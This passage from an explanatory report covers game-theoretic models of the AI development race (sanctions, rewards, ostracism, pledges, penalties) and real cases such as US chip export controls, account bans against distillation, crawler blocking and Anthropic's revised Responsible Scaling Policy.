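$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s+2W/R}.$$

Without sanctions, this threshold is a disaster chance of 0.78. It falls to 0.60 when $z$ is 1 and approaches 0.33 as $z$ approaches 1.5. Since 0.33 is the lower edge of the dilemma zone, a sanction that stalls both developers restores safety throughout the zone, and nobody has to impose it if everyone believes the threat.

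A real company might not be willing to stop its own work to stop a rival's. Sanctioners in the model always carry out this threat, even though they earn −1.0 against an unsafe rival and an ordinary safe developer would earn 0.6. While everyone is safe, both kinds of safe developer earn the same, so ordinary ones can replace sanctioners by chance. Unsafe work then becomes profitable again, and the population moves in a cycle.

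The sanction in the last row, which hurts the sanctioner little and the target a lot, has the opposite problem of preventing risks that are worth taking. If the chance of disaster is only 0.1, two unsafe developers would earn 69.3 each, more than the 51 they would get from working safely. But a sanctioner that meets an unsafe rival wins the prize and earns about 92, so sanctioners take over and everyone ends up with 51. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. It is less of a worry if disasters also harm outsiders, because fewer risks are then worth taking.

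### Helping a safe rival

Developers could instead reward safe rivals by sharing knowledge or staff with them. Suppose that help raises the recipient's speed by 3 and lowers the helper's by 1.5. Two developers that help each other both work at a speed of 2.5 and earn 126 per round, compared with 51 without help. But a safe developer that accepts help and gives none back works at a speed of 4 and takes the whole prize, earning 401 per round while the helper earns 1.

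Helpers therefore soon give way to safe developers who do not help, and these in turn give way to unsafe ones. Even so, helpers can get safe work started again. If help adds $g$ to the recipient's speed and takes $h$ from the helper's, helpers spread more easily than unsafe developers when

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1+g-h}{3s}.$$

This is 0.44 in the example. Help that costs more than it gives makes no improvement, whereas even a wasteful sanction can work.

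In the simulations, sanctions usually reduced unsafe work at least as much as rewards did, except when the helper gave up a lot to provide a reward and the recipient gained much more. But rewards never suppressed useful risk-taking, so Han and colleagues recommend them when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the danger is clearly high. Here again, they count only the developers' own losses.

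### Why a victim may keep quiet

A sanctioner has to know that its rival broke the rules, but often only the victim knows and must tell everyone else. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show that a threat to shun cheats permanently can remove the victim's incentive to report them.

In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol meet in pairs at random times. At each meeting, both people choose an effort $a$, which lowers their own payoff by $a^2$ and raises their partner's by $a+a^2$. If both make the effort, each gains $a$. If only one does, the other gains $a+a^2$.

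Suppose each person has two partners, and all future meetings with one partner are together worth as much as one meeting today. If people punish only those who cheat them personally, then at an effort of $a$ a cheater gains an extra $a^2$ now and loses $a$ later, so people can sustain an effort of up to 1. If everyone automatically learned of the cheating, the cheater would lose both partners, a loss of $2a$, and people could sustain an effort of up to 2.

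Now suppose that people can choose what to reveal. The three aim for an effort of 1.25, and Ann cheats Bob. If Bob tells Carol, they both shun Ann for ever. Bob and Carol then have only each other to lose, so they can trust each other only up to an effort of 1. Bob gets 1 today and 1 from future meetings, a total of 2. If he says nothing, Carol still makes an effort of 1.25, and he can cheat her for a gain of 1.25 + 1.56, or about 2.81, so he does better to keep quiet and cheat her.

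Ali and Miller prove that this problem is general. If people permanently shun cheats, nobody can expect more than they would get if each pair enforced its own agreements.

Forgiveness helps because Bob then has a reason to stay in good standing until Ann returns. Ali and Miller prove that temporary shunning does strictly better than permanent shunning if

$$r < 2\lambda(n-3),$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $\lambda$ is how often each pair meets and $r$ is how heavily people discount the future. In the example, $\lambda$ and $r$ are equal, so a community of four is large enough. The proof has each cheat return at a separate random time. If everyone returned together, the same arrangement would bring no gain.

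Permanent shunning can still work if everyone knows who has met whom and people can prove what happened when they met. If Bob met Ann and doesn't say what happened, others can infer that he is hiding something.

AI developers that promise one another to be careful could face Bob's choice. A developer that discovers a rival has broken the promise could report the breach, or quietly cut its own safety work while the others are still being careful. This is a reason to keep a public register of safety tests, and to let a developer back in once it has put things right.

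### Four conditions

Even if everyone knows who broke the rules, the excluded company will look for a way round. Suppose that access to a resource is worth $V$ to it and the best substitute is worth $S$. A willing seller would charge it an extra $M$, and returning under another name would cost it $K$. It will choose the cheapest of these, so exclusion costs it at most

$$\min(V-S,\;M,\;K).$$

If a company loses access worth 100, it could use a substitute worth 60, pay a willing seller an extra 30, or return under a new name for 2. The new name is the cheapest option, so exclusion costs the company only 2. The threat deters it from breaking a rule only if it would gain less than 2 by doing so.

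Shutting out a rule-breaker works only if it has no close substitute for what it is denied, the gatekeepers don't profit by selling to it anyway, and they can verify who their customers are. Strength in two of these conditions doesn't make up for weakness in the third.

The fourth condition is that there are few gatekeepers, because the excluded company needs only one of them to give in. If each gatekeeper independently has a 90% chance of holding firm, the chance that they all do is 73% with three gatekeepers but only 12% with twenty.

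### Chips for China

The largest attempt at exclusion in AI is the American effort to keep advanced chips from China. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips there. The controls apply to Chinese companies because of where they are based, regardless of what they have done, so a Chinese developer cannot regain access by being careful. The controls therefore show whether gatekeepers can withhold a resource, but not whether the threat of losing it improves anyone's behaviour.

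Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, about a third of the country's total AI computing power. That is the median estimate, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's total.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how much computing power had been diverted. It first added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these allegations may be false, but many smugglers must also have escaped notice. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of the diverted computing power had come to light, with a median of 25%, and arrived at a total of about 530,000. The other method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by how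 much each sold, and gave about 700,000. The second figure gives the first some support, but both depend on guesses about people who try to avoid detection.

An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, had earlier estimated the total at 452,000, with a range that overlaps heavily with Epoch AI's.

Few companies control the top of the supply chain, because Nvidia designs most of the chips that Chinese developers want. But many server makers, distributors and data centres handle the chips afterwards. In 2024, reporters for The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China.

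### The profit in selling anyway

Some of the people who were supposed to guard the chips allegedly sold them. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men with diverting servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the men's direction and posed as the final user, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The men allegedly deceived both Supermicro's compliance staff and government inspectors.

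The co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. One of the other men, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The third is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. If the allegations are true, some of a company's salespeople can profit from breaking rules that the company wants to obey.

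Another indictment, made public on 8 December, alleges that a Chinese executive working on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Epoch AI had already listed Megaspeed among its cases because the company had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites.

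Other gatekeepers did refuse. In a second case from March, three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, most with chips that needed a licence. A supplier's compliance checks stopped the order, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. The head of a firm that monitors the chip trade said "the money is just too good" (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

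A rough calculation supports him. Gerut reports that in February 2026 the Commerce Department announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China. If smugglers had a one-in-four chance of being fined twice the value of their goods, as Applied Materials was, they would expect to lose half the value of each shipment. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, so a smuggler would at least break even.

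Prison is a stronger deterrent, and the most serious charge in the Supermicro case carries up to 20 years. The government has also given its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another $44 million for enforcement.

### Who counts as Chinese?

Some Chinese companies did not need smugglers, because for about a year they could apparently buy chips openly through subsidiaries abroad. A US rule from November 2023 had required a licence for these sales. In January 2025, the US government moved the requirement into a broader regulation, and four months later it said it would not enforce the new parts of that regulation. This left exporters unsure whether the old requirement still applied.

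On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company is located. Data centres that already had such chips could keep using them until further notice.

*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, reads the guidance as an admission that enforcement had lapsed. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reports a claim that Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in this way. BIS described the guidance only as a clarification, but on either reading the gatekeepers did not know whom to refuse.

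The guidance also left Chinese developers free to rent chips in other countries. For training a model, a rented chip in Malaysia is a very close substitute for a smuggled one in Shenzhen. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit equals roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

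The same rule requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, which makes it more important to check who owns them. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*).

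### Do the controls still slow China down?

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 they have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The two measures differ, so they do not prove that the gap has shrunk, but after four years of controls it is still not large.

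The controls may still have made it larger. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or around 9% of the world's total. A developer that bought a third of its chips from smugglers at 1.5 to 2 times the normal price would also pay 17% to 33% more per chip on average. Nvidia says it provides no support for diverted systems.

China's own chips are not yet a close substitute for Western ones. American controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.

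Chinese companies also report delays. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has said its next model will be late and that Alibaba expects slower growth in its cloud business until 2028. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

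These are mostly forecasts, and a company that is late has reason to blame US policy. The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, lacked computing power because of limited capital as well as the export controls. Anthropic partly credits the controls for America's lead in computing power, but it competes with the companies they restrict.

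The controls probably raise costs for Chinese AI labs and slow them down without stopping them. This effect could also fade. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say that the shortage gives Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips. Once those chips are good enough, the US controls will no longer hold the labs back.

### Banned users who come back

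A developer that runs its model on its own servers can exclude a user by closing their account. Only a handful of companies control access to the strongest models. The main weakness is that an excluded user can return under a new identity, since opening another account costs far less than buying a server.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not offer in China. It said the companies were using the answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Losing one of 24,000 accounts barely reduces their access, so shutting them out requires finding and closing most of the accounts within a short time.

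Developers seem to have become better at shutting out rule-breakers. By November, stronger safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic were helping to delay Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes American AI companies clamping down on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. The new chip rule came in the same month, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from account bans.

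A criminal banned from Claude or ChatGPT can also download an open model that is a few months behind and run it privately, where no one can take it away. A ban therefore denies them only the abilities that open models do not yet have. It matters most in the first months after a developer releases a much stronger model.

Stricter identity checks would make bans more effective, but honest users would have to hand over documents too. A developer that adds these checks while its rivals do not therefore risks losing customers, which is the same problem a careful developer faces in the race.

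### Websites that block AI crawlers

AI developers collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. Website owners can ask a crawler to stay away by naming it in a file called robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that within a year, owners had put off limits more than a quarter of the text from the most important sources in one widely used dataset.

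This form of exclusion meets almost none of the four conditions. There are millions of gatekeepers. Copies of an article often exist on other sites, and a block does not remove pages a developer has already collected. A robots.txt file is only a request, and it relies on crawlers identifying themselves truthfully. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for access, estimated that 13% of requests from AI crawlers ignored these files in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit benefits when publishers worry about crawlers, so its figures need some caution.

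Blocking can also hurt the website. Zhao and Berman estimated in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) that large publishers lost 14% of their human visitors after blocking AI crawlers. One possible reason is that AI products send readers to the sites they can use. A publisher that blocks alone may lose readers while developers train on its competitors' articles instead.

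A larger gatekeeper could act for many small ones. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It can detect and block a crawler that ignores robots.txt, and a developer loses far more if Cloudflare shuts it out than if one newspaper does. A month later, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around blocks, which Perplexity disputed. Even a gatekeeper of Cloudflare's size still has to identify who is running a crawler.

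### The press as a regulator

Customers can exclude a developer by refusing to use its products, but first they have to know which products are unsafe. Journalists can investigate once on behalf of everyone and publish the evidence, so nobody has to rely on victims to pass it on. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) mentions several cases where coverage changed what companies did. For instance, after Vox revealed contract terms that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed those terms.

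In the model, users choose to always adopt AI products, never adopt them, or follow one of two news sources. The good source judges a product correctly with probability $q$ but costs money. The bad source is free but no more accurate than a coin toss. In one example, a developer earns 0.4 from each user who adopts its product, safety costs it 0.2, and the good source is right 90% of the time.

If every user follows the good source, a safe developer earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16 per user, and an unsafe one earns 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If users adopt everything, the unsafe developer earns 0.4 and the safe one 0.2. In general, with a share $k$ of users following the good source and the rest adopting everything, safety pays when

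$$k(2q-1)\times 0.4 > 0.2.$$

If the source is right 90% of the time, safety is worthwhile only if $k$ is above about 63%. At 75% accuracy, safety would not be worthwhile even if everybody followed the source.

A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and following the good source lowers the user's payoff by 0.05. Following it is better than adopting products blindly only when more than about 12% of products are unsafe. The population therefore swings between safe and unsafe development, as it did when users checked products themselves.

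The press may also fail to start the cycle. In the example, the population cycled when half of the developers began safe, but when only 45% did, every developer became unsafe and users gave up on AI. With somewhat different costs, 38.6% of about 1.2 million starting points ended in this collapse. However, the population could recover in simulations where people occasionally tried something new.

The model covers only harm to the people who use a product. It also treats a bad source as one whose reports are random, and coverage that consistently flattered or attacked AI companies could do more damage.

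### Researchers and customers who walk away

In April 2018, more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university. KAIST had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and the researchers feared that it would develop autonomous weapons. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop weapons without meaningful human control. The president gave that assurance, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

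The threat had several advantages. KAIST could not escape it by changing its name, foreign colleagues are hard for a university to replace, and the researchers gained nothing by abandoning the boycott. They also said from the start what KAIST could do to end it. But their terms were easy to meet. The president said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, the centre stayed open, and the agreement gave outsiders no way to inspect its work. The boycott produced a public promise, but there is little evidence about whether it changed any research.

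Consumers tried something similar in 2026. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work, just after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day, while new downloads fell 13%. Downloads of Claude rose by about half the same day. Within days, OpenAI added wording to the agreement to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

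The 295% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because few people delete the app on a normal day. The organisers claimed about 1.5 million participants in early March, or roughly 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI's employees also criticised the company, so the boycott may not have been what changed the agreement.

A boycott is easier for customers when they have a close substitute, whereas withholding chips from a developer works better when there is none. People could move from ChatGPT to Claude in minutes and give up very little. A business that has built its software around one developer's model would find it much harder to switch.

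## Can developers bind themselves?

Developers can also promise to restrain themselves, but a promise works only if breaking it leaves them worse off than keeping it. In the standard race example, a developer with a safe rival earns 51 per round by keeping a promise to work safely and 76.2 by breaking it, a gain of 25.2. The promise therefore works only if the developer would lose more than that in fines, customers or staff by breaking it.

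In economics, a commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes someone for breaking their own promise. For instance, a developer could deposit money with a third party and forfeit the deposit if it cuts back on safety. The size of the deposit needed depends on the promise's terms about rivals.

### Alone, if others do, or together

A unilateral pledge, meaning a promise to work safely whatever rivals do, gives a rival no reason to follow, because racing a safe developer still has a higher payoff than joining it in safe work. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow itself down but not the others. If the rival races, the developer's payoff is 0.6 per round if it keeps its word and 38.5 if it races too.

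A conditional pledge is a promise to work safely only if the rival does too. Once a developer makes this pledge, its rival's payoff is 51 if it works safely and 38.5 if it doesn't, so the rival does better to be safe.

| Developer's pledge | Rival's better choice | Developer earns if it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unsafe | 38.5 |
| Safe whatever the rival does | Unsafe | 0.6 |
| Safe only if the rival is safe | Safe | 51 |

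The conditional pledge still needs a penalty above 25.2, or the developer would cheat on its safe rival. It also needs fast detection, because a developer that copied its rival's last move in the race model reacted too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) raises the same problem for a US-China pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, but the pause would reassure each country only if that country could respond in time to the other's secret progress.

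In a joint pledge, developers sign an agreement together, and any developer that breaks it pays a penalty. With a penalty of 30, a developer whose partner works safely earns 46.2 by cheating and 51 by working safely, so it does better to keep the agreement. But if it expects its partner to cheat, it does better to cheat too, since cheating earns 8.5 and working safely earns only 0.6. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both developers keep the agreement and one where both break it. A penalty of 40 makes working safely the better choice whatever the partner does.

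Some joint pledges might hold without a penalty. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of racing later can be enough to make firms hold back now. Where racing and holding back are both equilibria, a joint statement could help just by convincing each firm that the other will hold back.

A unilateral slowdown can be useful. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

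### Punishing only those who promised

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add pledges to their race model. Before a race, two developers can agree to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and joining has a cost. Developers follow one of five strategies:

- Enforcers sign, work safely if the other developer signs, and slow down a partner that cheats.
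- Loyal signers do the same but never punish anyone.
- Cheats sign and then work unsafely.
- Open risk-takers refuse to sign and work unsafely.
- Safe outsiders refuse to sign but always work safely.

Enforcers and loyal signers make a conditional pledge to work safely, and they work unsafely if the other developer refuses to sign. When the chance of disaster is 0.5, an enforcer paired with an open risk-taker earns 38.5, as does the risk-taker, while two enforcers earn 51 each, minus the cost of joining, so enforcers spread. When the chance is only 0.1, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so open risk-takers spread instead, and nobody punishes them because they broke no promise.

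The pledges therefore avoid the over-regulation that came from punishing all unsafe work. A regulator could also avoid it by punishing unsafe work only where the risk is high, but the risk of a new technology is difficult to know. With voluntary pledges, developers choose for themselves, and in simulations they mostly took risks when the danger was low and worked safely when it was high.

However, the model again leaves out harm to outsiders. If that harm is large enough, open risk-taking is bad for society even when the chance of disaster is 0.1. It would still spread, and a scheme that punishes only broken promises could not deter it.

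The scheme also needs enough enforcers. A cheat earns 76.2 against a loyal signer. Against an enforcer that slows both developers by 1, it earns 27.2. If a share $x$ of signers are enforcers, a lone cheat does worse than an honest signer when

$$27.2x+76.2(1-x)<51,$$

which requires $x$ to be above about 51%. If enforcers can slow a cheat by 1 while slowing themselves by only 0.3, the cheat loses the race and about a third is enough. But like the sanctioners in the earlier model, enforcers can die out by chance while nobody cheats.

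Han and colleagues found that cheats could survive when enforcers lost a lot by punishing them. They suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation or having an outside institution impose the penalty. In their simulations, the institution worked about as well as the enforcers, but less well when its penalties were small. Most AI companies that announce pledges today face neither such an institution nor a rival with the power to slow them down.

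### Penalties that scare off members

A heavier penalty deters cheating, but it also makes joining riskier if auditors sometimes punish honest members by mistake. Suppose that an honest member gains $m$ per round from belonging to the agreement, and that cheating would bring it another $g$. Auditors catch a cheat with probability $p$ and wrongly convict an honest member with probability $q$. With a penalty of $F$, an honest member gains $m-qF$ and a cheat gains $m+g-pF$. Developers both join and comply only if

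$$\frac{g}{p-q}<F<\frac{m}{q}.$$

In the race example, $m$ is 12.5 (51 minus 38.5) and $g$ is 25.2. If auditors catch 80% of cheats and wrongly convict 10% of honest members, any penalty between 36 and 125 deters cheating and still attracts members. If they catch 50% and wrongly convict 20%, no penalty does both, because it would have to be above 84 to deter cheating and below 62.5 to attract members. Better audits or a reward for membership would help. If the government gave honest members a benefit worth 10 per round, the upper limit would rise from 62.5 to 112.5.

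This assumes that everyone races if one developer stays out. If the others would be careful anyway, staying out is worth 76.2 and nobody wants to join, even with no penalty. An agreement that takes effect only once every leading developer has signed avoids this problem, but any one of them can block it.

Developers can also protect themselves from wrongful punishment by signing only vague promises. A promise to "invest in safety" is hard to break, but it doesn't restrain anyone.

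### Paying for restraint

Payments between rivals could replace penalties. Suppose each of two developers promises to pay the other 40 for every round in which the other works safely. If both are safe, the payments cancel out and each earns 51. A developer that switches to unsafe work while its rival stays safe still pays 40 but receives nothing, so it earns 36.2. If its rival is unsafe, a developer earns 40.6 by working safely and 38.5 if it is unsafe too. Safe work is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. But the developers need a way to verify safe work and to make the loser of a race pay, and competition authorities might treat the arrangement as a cartel.

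*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) proposes a different use of payments. A matchmaker would find AI labs that could gain by sharing data, computing power or designs, and charge a fee for each deal. The fee would equal the extra damage expected from bringing powerful AI closer, and would pay for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Kapelko hopes this research would advance fast enough to make powerful AI safe before anyone releases it.

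The matchmaker would exclude labs that bypassed it from later deals. Suppose a deal is worth 100 to each lab and each pays 20 in fees. A lab that bypasses the matchmaker saves 20 once but loses 80 on every later deal. If there is one deal a year and a 90% chance each year that the race continues, those later deals have an expected value of 720, so the threat of exclusion deters the lab. If the chance is only 10%, they have an expected value of about 9, and the lab would rather save the fee. The threat is therefore weakest near the end of the race, when restraint matters most.

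The plan doesn't pay anyone to slow down, and each deal speeds up the labs, so its success depends on what the funded research achieves. Kapelko proves that if too much of that research also makes AI more capable, adding more deals cannot make the plan succeed. In a stricter version of the calculation, if any of it does, the plan fails once there are enough deals. Kapelko would fund only projects that score low on a measure of this effect, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute how to classify some work, such as studies of how models work internally.

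Kapelko also assumes that deals between labs are worth making despite the fee. If a deal raised the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the fee would be $10 billion, and labs might make no deals. That would avoid the extra risk but leave the research unfunded. The payments of 40 in the race example seem a more direct way to slow developers down, although they need much stronger verification.

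### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known attempt by an AI developer to bind itself is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company promised stricter safeguards once its models reached certain capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. It also promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time.

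The pledge looked unilateral but had an escape clause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it do so if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Many people still read this conditional pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them.

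Anthropic could also change the details of its own rules. In 2024, it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level of its safeguards, known as ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It said such insiders did not significantly affect the risks in question. These changes may have been sensible, but a developer that sets its own rules can also change them when compliance becomes difficult.

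The policy did have some effect. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. This is the company's own account, but the filters and the other companies' policies do exist.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause. Its main reason was that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Anthropic also gave several practical reasons:

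- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- The US government had done little about AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report described the highest level of security for models as "currently not possible".

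Williams and Freund add that the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. A regulator faces the same problem when it asks developers whether their models are risky.

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its promise matches the race example, where a developer that keeps a unilateral pledge earns 0.6. But the company said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals moved ahead, so no one saw whether it would have kept the promise.

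Keeping a promise to pause would also have become more expensive. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Payments promised years ahead are a commitment device that works against a pause, because the company would still owe them during it.

### What version 3 promises instead

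The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they already are. It will publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress, but it does not treat the goals as binding. It will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

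Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed important information from the public version. A model counts as highly capable if it could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic has let METR review its reports anyway. Protecting its models from theft by well-resourced states is now mostly a recommendation for the industry.

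An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
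| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the case where a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although the race is most dangerous then. A single careless company can release Anthropic from the second promise, whatever the others do.

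Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. A conditional pledge influences a rival only if the rival expects the company that made it to notice and match the rival's caution. Competitors would have more reason to expect this if an outside body judged the evidence.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors had weaker ones, but now starts from weaker safeguards that it will raise if competitors raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead. They worry that the company has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others will use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have warned the public convincingly, whereas a report that admits high risk and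 justifies continuing would attract less attention.

They nevertheless came to see the new version more positively. They had never thought a pause likely, and they think it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not keep. Existing protections also stayed in place, and the risk reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. This defence is reasonable if the old promise was empty. But if the company might have kept it, the promise had some value, and more reporting does not replace it, because a developer can report a risk accurately and still take it.

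The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development and faster development encourages still weaker commitments. In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. *AI Safety Newsletter #75* describes this as a proposal for the industry to slow down collectively, which fits Anthropic's argument in February that it could not slow down alone.

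### Critics impose a cost

On 18 November 2026, before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. They also accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

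The signatories disagree about much else. They include Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, and Nate Soares, who heads a group that warns AI could cause human extinction. In *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) also mentions Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and is a leading advocate of faster AI development. Some signatories run or co-founded other AI companies.

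Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" is unfair. The criticism is stronger if it means that the company benefited for years from a promise that sounded firmer than it was. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that two months earlier, when a departing researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives", Anthropic replied that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. That could be true even though the company had dropped its pledge, since its competitors may be less careful.

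Withdrawing the promise does not seem to have cost Anthropic much money before the statement. Its leaked prospectus in September set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to a Reuters report cited in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A public campaign just before a listing could cost the company more, because it would reach investors when the company most needs them.

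The critics singled out Anthropic, although they acknowledge that its rivals are racing too. Punishing a company that withdrew a promise while sparing those that never made one is close to what Han and colleagues recommend. But other developers may conclude that it is safer to promise nothing, just as a heavy penalty can deter potential members from joining an agreement.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

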